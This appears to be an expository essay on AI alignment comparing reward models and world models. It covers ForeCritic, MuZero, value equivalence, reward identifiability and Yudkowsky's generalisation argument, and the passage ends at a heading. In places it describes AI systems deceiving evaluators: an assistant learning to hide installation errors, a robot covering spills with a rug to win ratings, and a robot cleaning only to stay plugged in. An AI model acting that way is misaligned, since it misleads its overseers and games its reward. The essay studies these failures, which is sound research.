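Lee and colleagues work with agents that write machine-learning programs. An agent drafts a program, runs it and uses the score to try to improve it, and one run can take hours. Some recent agents save time by using a language model to predict how each program would perform. Lee and colleagues argue that the agent only needs to identify which program would do better. They use the term World Reward Model for a model that makes this choice directly from the task and the candidate programs, without making a forecast first.

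A verdict that one program is better can mean that it wins more often or that it scores higher on average. In an example from the paper, one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins slightly more often, but its average score is only about 0.31. A model trained on winners, as ForeCritic is, would prefer the second program, while a model trained on scores would prefer the first.

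The central theorem concerns what a prediction can add to a choice. Write $\eta_k$ for the probability that program $k$ wins, given everything known before any program runs, and $\pi_k$ for the probability that the agent picks it after imagining the runs. If the imagined runs draw only on what was already known, the agent's chance of picking the winner satisfies

$$\sum_k \pi_k \eta_k \le \max_k \eta_k$$

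The left side is a weighted average of the winning probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If program A wins with probability 0.7 and the agent picks A 80% of the time, the agent is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Always picking A would give 0.7. More imagined runs can bring the agent closer to 0.7 but never past it. The theorem assumes that the agent gathers no new evidence, so it doesn't apply if the agent first tries a program on a small sample of the data.

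This result sets an upper limit on how well world models can do, but it doesn't rank them below direct selectors. A world model that knew the true odds could get arbitrarily close to that limit by averaging over enough imagined runs. Lee and colleagues also prove that any pattern of choices made through predictions could come from a direct selector, and vice versa.

The theorem also doesn't cover networks of finite size. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 already has all the information needed for the answer, but will usually do better by writing down the intermediate products. A network of limited size may benefit from predicting a run step by step for the same reason. Lee and colleagues leave it to experiments to show which approach gets closer to the ceiling.

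They do show that predicting everything can go badly wrong. In their example, a run produces a log of eleven yes-or-no entries, of which only the first, whether the program succeeded, matters. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. The other ten entries are irrelevant, and each is "yes" with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Suppose the world model has only one adjustable number per program and must use it as the probability of "yes" for all eleven entries. Maximum likelihood sets that number to the average:

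$$\hat\theta_A = \frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16, \qquad \hat\theta_B = \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85$$

The model therefore picks B, the worse program, every time. The same model fitted only to the first entry would learn 0.8 and 0.3 and pick A. Adding a single parameter for the first entry would also have fixed the problem, so the example shows that a model too small for its log can pick the worse program, but not how often this happens. Real logs resemble the example in that a few words give the result and thousands describe progress.

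ForeCritic has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models used as judges. The two best judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, are older models, and their scores come from another paper that used the whole collection of pairs, so the tests were not exactly the same. On 9,879 pairs used to test both models, a general-purpose model of ForeCritic's size scored 53.1% and ForeCritic scored 79.9%.

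Many test pairs included a program that was also in ForeCritic's training data. ForeCritic was 71.5% accurate on the 501 pairs in which both programs were new. All 26 tasks appeared in training, so this figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on new kinds of task. When ForeCritic replaced most of the runs inside an agent called AIDE, the average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds and the average score barely changed, though each task had only one scored run.

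The gap in accuracy is good evidence that learning from real results helps, but much weaker evidence that predicting verdicts works better than predicting states, because ForeCritic trained on thousands of executed programs and the judges did not. A fairer comparison would be with a world model of the same size, trained on the logs of the same runs. Lee and colleagues write that they would have liked to compare training signals at matched scale.

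Like InstructGPT's reward model, ForeCritic ranks options for another system to act on. But if it picks the wrong program, anyone can discover the error by running both. People still had to choose the test score as the measure of a good program, and ForeCritic could predict that score accurately even if it were a poor measure.

### What a model trained on reward can leave out

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, falls between ForeCritic and an ordinary world model. It imagines a sequence of states, but it is trained only on predictions that matter for winning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three connected networks. The first turns the board into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.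 The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves look promising and who is likely to win. MuZero uses these networks to search many possible continuations before choosing a move.

During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead along a recorded game. The loss compares the predicted reward with the observed reward, the predicted value with the eventual result, and the predicted moves with those favored by the search. No part of the loss compares the hidden state with the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and that the system can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

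Those rules were good enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman system that had the real rules of Go, chess and shogi. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect one even in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari games, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be due to errors in the model.

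*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* supplies the general idea behind such models. It concerns the Bellman update, which estimates how good a state is by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Here π is the policy that chooses the action, $v$ is a function that assigns values to states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The expectation uses the model's predictions of the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if both produce the same result for every Bellman update with those policies and functions.

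Suppose mopping leaves a floor shiny with probability 0.5, dull with probability 0.4 and wet with probability 0.1. A faulty model gives 0.9, 0 and 0.1. If the householder values a shiny or dull floor at 1 and a wet one at 0, the expected value of mopping is 0.9 under both the true probabilities and the faulty model, ignoring immediate rewards and discounting. The faulty model is therefore as good as the true one for deciding whether to mop. Now suppose she comes to value dull floors at 0. The expected value falls to 0.5 under the true probabilities but stays at 0.9 under the faulty model. The change in her preferences has made a harmless error serious, even though mopping has the same effects on the floor as before.

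How much a model can leave out depends on how many policies and value functions it must be value equivalent for. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) explains that only the true model is value equivalent for every possible policy and function, and that narrowing either set can only add to the models that qualify. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models trained for value equivalence can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also says that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

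The omissions matter for safety when someone later wants to use the model for another purpose. If the cleaning robot's reward has depended only on a photograph of the room, its model may keep no trace of whether the floor under the rug is wet. An engineer who then adds a penalty for hidden damp, or inspects the hidden state for signs of it, may find that the model lacks the information. This loss is possible but not certain. A large network that began with broad knowledge may keep much that its reward never depended on, especially if training stops early. A smaller network trained to copy the robot's behaviour with less computation would have less room for it. An engineer who wants the model to keep track of the damp can add it to what the model must predict, though this uses some of the model's capacity.

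### What explicit states buy

A model that keeps explicit states can be used for goals that nobody had in mind during training. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called StateFactory. A language model turns the text that an agent receives into a list of objects, each with its own attributes, and does the same for the goal. The reward is the similarity between the two lists, so no reward model has to be trained on examples.

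Suppose the goal is a clean mug in the cabinet, and the mug is clean but still on the table. StateFactory finds the object that best matches the goal's mug and compares their attributes one by one. If "clean" scores 1 for a perfect match and "on the table" scores 0.2 for its similarity to "in the cabinet", the reward is their average, 0.6. Anyone who doubts the reward can see which attribute lowered it, which they can't do with a score from an ordinary reward model.

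Shen and colleagues tested StateFactory on 2,454 sequences of actions from five text environments, including household tasks, shopping and simple science experiments. They measured error with a distance that is 0 when predicted and true rewards rise and fall together exactly, and about 0.71 when the two are uncorrelated. StateFactory's average error was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the best language model acting as a judge and 0.282 for a reward model trained on all five environments. Reward models trained on one environment had errors 138% higher, on average, in the others. Breaking the text into objects and attributes seems to account for much of StateFactory's accuracy, since comparing raw text with the goal gave an error of 0.57.

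The comparison with trained reward models is uneven, because those had 1.5 billion parameters and StateFactory used a language model with 20 billion. The best judge used the same language model as StateFactory, so that comparison is fairer, and the judge did better in two of the five environments. The "true" rewards are also partly a convention, because they rise by equal amounts at each step of an expert's route, whether or not each step makes equal progress toward the goal. Still, the scores helped an agent choose actions, raising its success rate in the household environment from 34% to 56%.

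StateFactory does not need people to label outcomes, but somebody still has to state the goal in terms that a list of attributes can express. "The floor is dry" is easy to express this way, but "the kitchen feels welcoming" is much harder. For a goal like that, the householder's comparisons may be the best data available.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a more general reason to expect explicit dynamics, or at least something equivalent to them. They consider an agent that receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent need not contain any separate world model. They assume only that its chance of achieving each goal, for all goals with up to $n$ steps, is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible. They then prove that its choices alone reveal each transition probability $P$ of the environment,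 with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to push a door ten times and offers it two ways to succeed. It can press a red button first and then have the door open at most $k$ times, or press a blue button first and then have it open more than $k$ times. If the door opens with probability 0.8, a perfect agent will press blue for every $k$ up to 7 and red from 8 onwards. The engineer can infer the probability from the switch at 8 out of 10 without asking about the door. With $\delta = 0.1$, the error for this probability is guaranteed to be at most about 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps.

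The Jeffrey–Bolker result shows that the same preferences fit many combinations of belief and desire. Richens and colleagues can still recover beliefs from choices because they set the agent's goals themselves and assume that it achieves them in the real environment. Their method derives a world model from a policy and its goals, while planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. None of these methods derives both the goal and the world model from the policy alone, which is a good reason to distinguish the two even when one network contains both.

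The theorem is compatible with ForeCritic's success. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. ForeCritic settles one comparison at a time by one fixed standard, so it has even less need to represent how a program runs. The case for a full world model gets stronger as an agent takes on more goals and longer ones, much as the set of value-equivalent models shrinks when a model must work for more policies and value functions.

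The original theorem applies to agents that see the whole state of their environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. In tests on small random environments with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the dynamics with low average error even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

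Neither paper shows that an agent uses the recovered model to plan. The agent's choices contain the information, but it might never consult anything like a model when making them. Richens and colleagues nonetheless suggest that overseers could extract the model and use it to check whether an agent's plans are safe. This check is less reliable for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound with 101-step goals and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet that standard of competence while treating a fire with that probability as impossible, and the extracted model would also omit the fire.

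## Checking what the training data have settled

A reward model and a world model can both fit their training data perfectly and still be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind would never reveal. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. When a quantity is not identifiable, the builder needs a different kind of data or an extra assumption, so it helps to identify such quantities before paying for more labels.

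### Rewards that fit the same choices

Some of the differences that data cannot settle are harmless. Suppose a designer assigns every state a number, called its potential, and adds to each reward the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this never changes which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general form of this operation, known as potential shaping:

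$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ is the potential, which must be 0 in any state that ends the task, and γ is the discount on future reward. If there is no discounting and the potential is 0 in the hall and 3 in the kitchen, the cleaning robot gains 3 by entering the kitchen and loses 3 by leaving. A plain bonus of 3 for entering would encourage it to go in and out repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a potential. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other safe change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number.

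Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions can be distinguished using each source of data. They group together all the reward functions that would produce identical data, and check whether the functions in a group would work equally well in use. Demonstrations by a noisy expert, for example, don't rule out potential shaping. They also don't determine how reward is divided among the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same. If mopping dries the floor nine times in ten, a reward of 1 for a dry floor and 0 for a wet one averages 0.9, but so does a reward of 0 for a dry floor and 9 for a wet one. On a floor that dries only half the time, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5. The demonstrations had settled only the average reward under the old dynamics. Comparisons between outcomes do better, because an evaluator who sees a dry floor next to a wet one will choose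 the dry one.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that an evaluator who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. An example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An evaluator who never errs ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so her choices cannot show which prize is on offer. An evaluator who errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would choose the safe option over winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9 and once in 60,000 if it were 11, so her error rate can show which prize it is.

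This is a poor method in practice, because it would take tens of thousands of labels on a single pair and the engineer would have to trust the logistic formula at its extreme. Asking the evaluator whether she would take the gamble is much easier. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between gambles determine the reward up to its scale and a harmless form of potential shaping, except for transitions that the agent could never reach.

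Adding a constant to every score makes no difference when each answer gets a single score, but it can greatly change an agent's behavior when the agent collects reward at each step. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. If evaluators compare only segments of equal length and judge them by total reward, rewards of −1 and +1 per step predict the same choices. However, an agent that receives −1 per step heads quickly to the goal, while one that receives +1 avoids it for as long as possible.

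### Odd goals or ordinary mistakes

A householder who leaves the dishes until morning may not mind dirty dishes, or she may mind them and keep putting the job off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that watching her behaviour can never settle this. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her biases. Even someone who knew exactly what she would do in every situation, and exactly how the environment worked, could explain her behaviour in several ways:

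| Reading | Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed habit and ignores reward |

All of these predict every action she takes, and preferring simpler explanations does little to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each reading in the table needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is close to the minimum. A few more symbols will also reverse the signs of both the reward and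 the planner in any sensible explanation, which produces one that has the opposite goals and fits just as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the ones in the table, because it must specify which of her habits are biases and how strong each one is. They offer this only as a conjecture, and the sign reversal doesn't depend on it. The conjecture is the weakest part of the case, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way of producing something as complicated as human behaviour. Excluding the readings in the table also takes very little extra information, although similar ones might then take their place.

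A similar argument seems to apply to physics. One could describe the history of the universe as simple laws acting on initial conditions, or as an empty beginning followed by one enormous law that lists every event. An odd split between laws and initial conditions does no harm in a world model as long as its predictions are right, including those for actions nobody has tried. But a robot that acts on someone's behalf has to keep her reward and discard her mistakes, so it needs to separate the two correctly.

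Reward models fitted to comparisons avoid this problem by assuming, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that evaluators tend to choose the option with the higher score. If an engineer instead assumed that evaluators tend to choose the option with the lower score, and reversed the sign of every score, the predictions and the loss would be identical. No number of comparisons could show which assumption was right. The usual one is obviously better, but people know this from living with other people, not from the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

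### Beliefs inside the labels

Even a sensible evaluator's choices reflect more than her goals. In the grid where each step earns −1, suppose two agents start five steps from the goal. One takes two steps towards it and the other takes two steps away, so both earn −2. If evaluators judged segments by total reward alone, as the usual method assumes, they would be indifferent between the two segments.

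Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which compares a segment with the best the agent could have done. When the dynamics involve no chance, the regret of a segment σ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a state onwards. At the start $V^*$ is −5. The agent that moved towards the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the regrets into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that an evaluator prefers the first segment.

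Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer it too, though they did not survey anyone about this pair. They did collect people's choices for another grid, in which a delivery agent gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for running into a sheep. Regret predicted those choices better than total reward did, and it also produced better policies. The method assumes that people can recognise a good move, which is less likely in a field they know little about.

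The value $V^*$ depends on the dynamics, so a label based on regret contains a prediction as well as a preference. If the householder wrongly believes that a corridor leads to the kitchen, she will approve of a robot that goes down it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) allows for such mistakes by assuming that people add the reward they have seen to the reward they expect after the segment ends. It shows that, under this assumption, an agent can still infer a person's goals when her beliefs are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

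The formula for regret helps to explain how this is possible. Writing $V$ for the reward the evaluator anticipates, correctly or not, and splitting the total into single steps gives

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

If an engineer ignored anticipation and fitted an ordinary reward model to her choices, the model would learn the quantity in brackets, up to a constant per step. In the grid, this quantity is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. It is the original reward after potential shaping, with her anticipated reward as the potential. If she anticipates no reward once the task is over, an agent that adds up the learned rewards to the end of the task will make the right choices even if she was wrong about the corridor, because it loses the credit for entering the corridor when it has to turn back.

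An agent that looks only a step or two ahead doesn't account for the later loss of this credit, so it inherits the evaluator's mistake. Much the same is true of language models. As Knox and colleagues note, the best-known applications treat a segment as a single step, and training normally stops when the answer is finished. If an evaluator prefers one piece of cleaning advice because she thinks it will work, her belief stays in the score whether or not the advice works.

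### Results that look the same to the evaluator

Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes a software assistant that installs programs and can suppress error messages, while its user sees only a log. When the log shows no errors, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted it. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, ordinary training on her feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors.

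Lang and colleagues prove that when training of this kind fails to produce the best policy, the policy it does produce has at least one of two faults. It may increase the evaluator's overestimate of its results, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may accept a real loss to stop her underestimating them, which they call overjustification. Their example of overjustification is an assistant that fills the log with details the user would rather not see, so that she won't suspect it of skipping the work.

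An engineer could try to correct for this by modelling what the evaluator believes. Suppose the householder rates tidy-looking photographs of her kitchen, and the engineer knows that when she sees one, she thinks there is a 90% chance the floor is clean and a 10% chance a rug is hiding a spill. If a clean floor is worth 10 to her and a hidden spill 0, she will value the photograph at 9. She would also value it at 9 if a clean floor were worth 8 and a hidden spill 18, because 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9. Both sets of values fit all her choices between photographs equally well, but a robot that adopted the second would cover every spill it found.

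Lang and colleagues prove in general which rewards remain possible under this kind of ambiguity, assuming unlimited comparisons and a known model of the evaluator's beliefs. In some environments the ambiguity disappears, and small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. In others it allows rewards whose best policies are very bad under the true reward, whereas potential shaping doesn't change which policies are best. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, allowing for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy three times and ordinary training never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

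### What a perfectly fitted world model leaves open

World models have similar problems, some harmless and some not. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study world models that predict latent states in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. They assume linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and observations that contain the whole state. A photograph of a rug would not meet the last assumption. Under these assumptions, a perfectly trained model recovers the latent state and the effects of every action, apart from a rotation or reflection of the latent space. This holds only if the true state variables are easier to predict than any nonlinear mixture of them, and the recorded actions vary in every direction when the state is held fixed.

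To see why actions must vary, suppose that the next level of damp on a floor is 0.8 times the present level minus 0.5 times the mopping effort. If the robot always sets its effort equal to the damp level, the damp falls to 0.3 times its present level at each step. A model in which damp falls by that much whether or not anyone mops fits every record. For a floor with a damp level of 1 that nobody mops, this model predicts 0.3, but the correct value is 0.8.

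A little variation in the actions makes the error detectable, but only barely. If the robot's effort differs from the damp level by random amounts with a variance of 0.01, the faulty model adds only 0.0025 to the average squared error on the training data. Its squared error for the unmopped floor is 0.25, a hundred times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the possible amplification is inversely proportional to the variation in the least varied direction of action. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that the model is accurate for actions the robot rarely took.

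Hidden causes are harder to deal with. Suppose half of all spills are water, which mops up easily, and half are varnish, which doesn't. A cleaner who can smell the difference mops only the water, and the log records the spill, the mopping and the result but not the smell. In the log, mopping always works, but a robot that mopped every spill would succeed only half the time. A longer log of the same cleaner's work would show the same misleading pattern.

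Some logs, such as a video of someone working, don't record which actions were taken. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) shows that such recordings can still determine what each action does if the demonstrators are varied enough and the actions have distinct enough effects. The names of the actions remain arbitrary, so a model might identify mopping as a distinct action but label it only "action 3".

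Training data also leave a world model's latent states partly undetermined. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), reordering the objects or rescaling the latent variables can leave the learned mechanisms unchanged, so demanding exact recovery is usually a mistake. Rotating a latent space also preserves the distances between states, so a planner that tries to get close to a goal state will choose the same actions. These changes can cause problems when someone gives a single latent number a meaning. For example, an engineer might penalise the robot whenever the fourth latent number is high, because that number has tracked damp, but retraining the world model may turn it into a mixture of damp and clutter. *DSReg* (2026) aims for a stricter standard, in which each latent number corresponds to one variable of the world. The order and signs of the numbers may still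 change, and a flipped sign would make the penalty push the robot towards damp floors.

### Which gaps more data would close

Larger samples reduce ordinary sampling error in both models. If a person picks one option in eight of ten choices, a wide range of preferences could explain the result, but the range is much narrower if they pick it in eight hundred of a thousand. More data also helps with actions the robot has rarely taken, as long as it keeps taking them. Closing the other gaps requires something other than a larger sample.

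| Left open by the data | What would help |
|---|---|
| A constant reward per step | Comparing segments of different lengths, if evaluators judge by total reward |
| Whether behaviour reflects a goal or a mistake | An assumption about how the person errs |
| The values of outcomes that look the same to the evaluator | Showing her what the photograph leaves out |
| The effects of an action that always goes with the same state | Varying the action while the state stays the same |
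| A hidden cause behind the recorded actions | Recording the cause, or choosing some actions at random |
| The order or sign of latent variables | A few states with known labels, if anyone needs to read the variables |

A robot can fill several of the gaps in its world model on its own by trying things and recording what happens, though some experiments would be too dangerous. It can't fill the gaps in its reward model this way, because a person has to answer new questions or look at the result more closely. Even then, observing more of the person's behaviour won't separate their goals from their mistakes unless we assume something about one or the other.

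### Testing the choices as well as the predictions

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs of options held back from training. That accuracy can be high even when the model leads to bad choices. Suppose 0.5% of the test photographs show a rug over a spill, and the model gives these a 10 when they deserve a 0. It scores every other photograph correctly, including the mopped kitchens that deserve a 9. The average error is 0.05, but a robot that follows these scores and always has a rug available will cover each spill instead of mopping it, losing 9 points every time.

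Some simple algebra shows what the test is missing. Let ε be the average error on the test data, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which either the agent's policy or the best policy makes any outcome more common than it was in the test. The reward model's estimate for each policy can then be wrong by at most $C\varepsilon$. The agent chose its policy because the model rated it at least as highly as the best one, so

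$$\text{regret} \le 2C\varepsilon$$

A robot that always uses the rug makes hidden spills 200 times as common as in the test, so $C$ is 200 and the bound on regret is 2 × 200 × 0.05 = 20, which is no guarantee on a ten-point scale. If rugs had made up 20% of the test photographs and the average error had still been 0.05, $C$ would have been 5 and the regret at most 0.5. Low error is therefore reassuring only if the test includes enough of the outcomes the agent might cause.

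Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked for this problem in language models, adapting a definition of regret from earlier work by Fluri and others. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each copy, they measured its accuracy and how much of the possible improvement a language model achieved when using it.

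More accurate copies generally gave better results, but copies of similar accuracy could give quite different ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model against it. With reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted results better when the test compared high-ranking answers with middling ones, probably because training had pushed the language model towards high-ranking answers. The true standard was always another reward model, and the errors came from labels reversed at random. People's mistakes are more systematic, so these experiments may understate the problem.

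One-step accuracy can mislead in the same way for a world model. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all fifty steps of a plan right only about 60% of the time. Even a single error can ruin a plan that relies on it. Suppose a model predicts every transition in the house correctly except one, where it predicts that the robot can drive through a wall. It will look nearly perfect in a one-step test, but a planner that uses it will send the robot into the wall whenever that is the shortest route.

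A builder can adapt the method of Wen and colleagues to test either kind of model. The builder fits several models to the same data, plans with each one, and scores every resulting choice with the others. Large disagreements point to questions that the data have not settled and that affect what the robot does. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models fitted to the same photographs will probably all give the rug a high score. The builder therefore also has to carry out some of the chosen plans and check the results. This is usually straightforward for the world model, since the log records when the robot hits the wall. For the reward model, rating another photograph would only repeat the error, so the householder has to lift the rug before she rates the result.

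## Judging which model will hold up in new situations

Engineers can test a cleaning robot in some situations in advance, but over years of work it will also meet things nobody thought to test, such as cork floors or a cleaning product that went on sale after the engineers had finished collecting data. These cases are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike those in a model's training data. Someone who depends on both a reward model and a world model will want to know which is more likely to fail on them.

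Performance in training does not show which model will hold up in new situations. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. It argues that standard testing is therefore not enough to assure the safety of general systems in wide use. This applies to world models as much as to reward models, so if reward models are more fragile, there must be another reason.

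### The argument that facts correct beliefs and leave preferences alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known reason in 2022. In a long list of obstacles to making very capable AI safe, available on MIRI's website, he writes, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions."

A system that predicts the wrong thing makes a measurable error, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Training also corrects bad ways of forming beliefs, because they produce many errors. These corrections tend to fit together because they all concern the same world. Yudkowsky thinks a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, isn't corrected in this way, because many such rules are self-consistent and an agent could reflect on any of them at length without finding a reason to change it.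 The agent may therefore do what its trainers want in every case they test and something else in others, without making a failed prediction that would reveal the difference. He concludes that once a system's abilities start to carry over to very new situations, they will carry over further than its good behaviour does.

Suppose the robot moves to a house with cork floors. Its world model gives a mopped floor a 0.9 probability of drying within an hour, an estimate weighted as if it came from ten past moppings, nine of which dried in time. Cork dries within an hour only one time in five. After 40 moppings, 8 of which dry in time, the estimate falls to (9 + 8)/(10 + 40) = 0.34. After 100 at the same rate, it is 0.26. The robot needs no human labels for this because it can check the floor an hour after each mopping.

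The new household also hates the smell of pine, which the old one liked. The reward model scores a pine-scented kitchen 8 out of 10, but these people would score it 3. After 100 moppings the model's score is still 8, because the robot observes no ratings while it works.

Several further points support Yudkowsky's argument, and each can stand or fall without the others.

A system that weighs evidence badly will do badly at both astrophysics and economics, so training on either subject can expose the fault. But a system that cares little about people's welfare can still do well at both. To get an accurate picture of the world economy, a developer can build a system that reasons well and looks up the facts. That won't make the system prefer any particular state of the economy. Training has to target that preference directly, and the more complicated the desired state is, the more the training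 has to cover.

Correct behaviour can also come from the wrong goal. A robot that wants only to stay plugged in, and has worked out that people will keep it charged if it cleans well, will mop as carefully as a robot that wants clean floors. Training therefore cannot favour one over the other. They will behave differently when the first robot finds another way to reach a socket, because it will no longer have a reason to clean.

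When training only partly succeeds, a system with some skill at a hard task meets obstacles that push it to acquire the remaining skills, but a system with only some of the intended values may have no similar pressure to acquire the others.

Finally, a capable system can repair its own abilities. Suppose a model has practised base-10 logarithms only on three-digit numbers, whose logarithms all begin with 2. Asked for the logarithm of 5,000, it answers 2.7 instead of about 3.7. If it goes on to use the answer, it will find that 10 to the power of 2.7 is about 500, and correcting the mistake will help it whatever its goal. Now suppose the same model has learned from people's ratings to flatter them. It may well detect the flattery, but no calculation comes out wrong. Whether it tries to stop depends on its existing goals, which are what need repair.

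Human evolution is the main evidence Yudkowsky offers. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time their desires served that end fairly well. People later applied their abilities to new problems such as landing on the Moon, but their desires also led them to use contraception, which reduces the number of descendants they leave. MIRI's list describes this as the only known case in which an optimising process has produced a general intelligence. One case is weak evidence about training methods that work quite differently. Engineers can choose a network's data, look inside it and correct it while it is still learning, and natural selection had no equivalent. How far people's desires have strayed from leaving descendants is also debatable, since there are more than eight billion people and many want more children than they have.

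### A loss function corrects whatever it measures

Critics of the argument reply that the loss function does the correcting, and developers decide what goes into it. If half the examples in the training and test sets concern right and wrong conduct, the loss function penalizes a system as much for learning the wrong preferences as for learning false facts.

This is correct about training. If the new household rated every cleaning, and the reward model also treated its old estimate as worth ten cases, its score for pine would fall from 8 to (10 × 8 + 40 × 3)/50 = 4 after 40 ratings and to about 3.5 after 100. The estimate for cork follows much the same path.

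Beliefs also go uncorrected when no loss measures them. MuZero's model learns only to predict rewards, values and moves, so an error in how it represents the board can persist indefinitely if it never affects those predictions. A world model with frozen parameters will go on predicting that cork dries quickly for as long as the robot runs. Saying that reality corrects beliefs means that sensors record what happened and a training procedure uses the record.

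The remaining difference is in the supply of data. Every action the robot takes produces another transition to learn from, with almost no extra effort, while every rating takes somebody's time. If the household rates one cleaning in ten, the hundred moppings that lower the estimate for cork to 0.26 will lower the score for pine only to 5.5. This is a real difference in practice, but a builder can narrow it by paying for more ratings, which would hardly be possible if it were a difference in kind.

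The critics also dispute the claim that learning half a set of values does nothing to lead a system towards the other half. A system that has learned never to lie, but not the exceptions, will lose marks when an evaluator asks what to tell a murderer who is looking for his victim. As it gets the easy cases right, its remaining mistakes and their corrections become more subtle. This seems right as long as evaluators keep supplying hard cases and recognise good answers to them. Such correction helps less with outcomes too dangerous to stage. As MIRI notes in its list, trainers cannot let a system do something lethal in order to mark it wrong, so they have to hope that what it learned in safe cases carries over.

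### The same kind of network should fail in the same way

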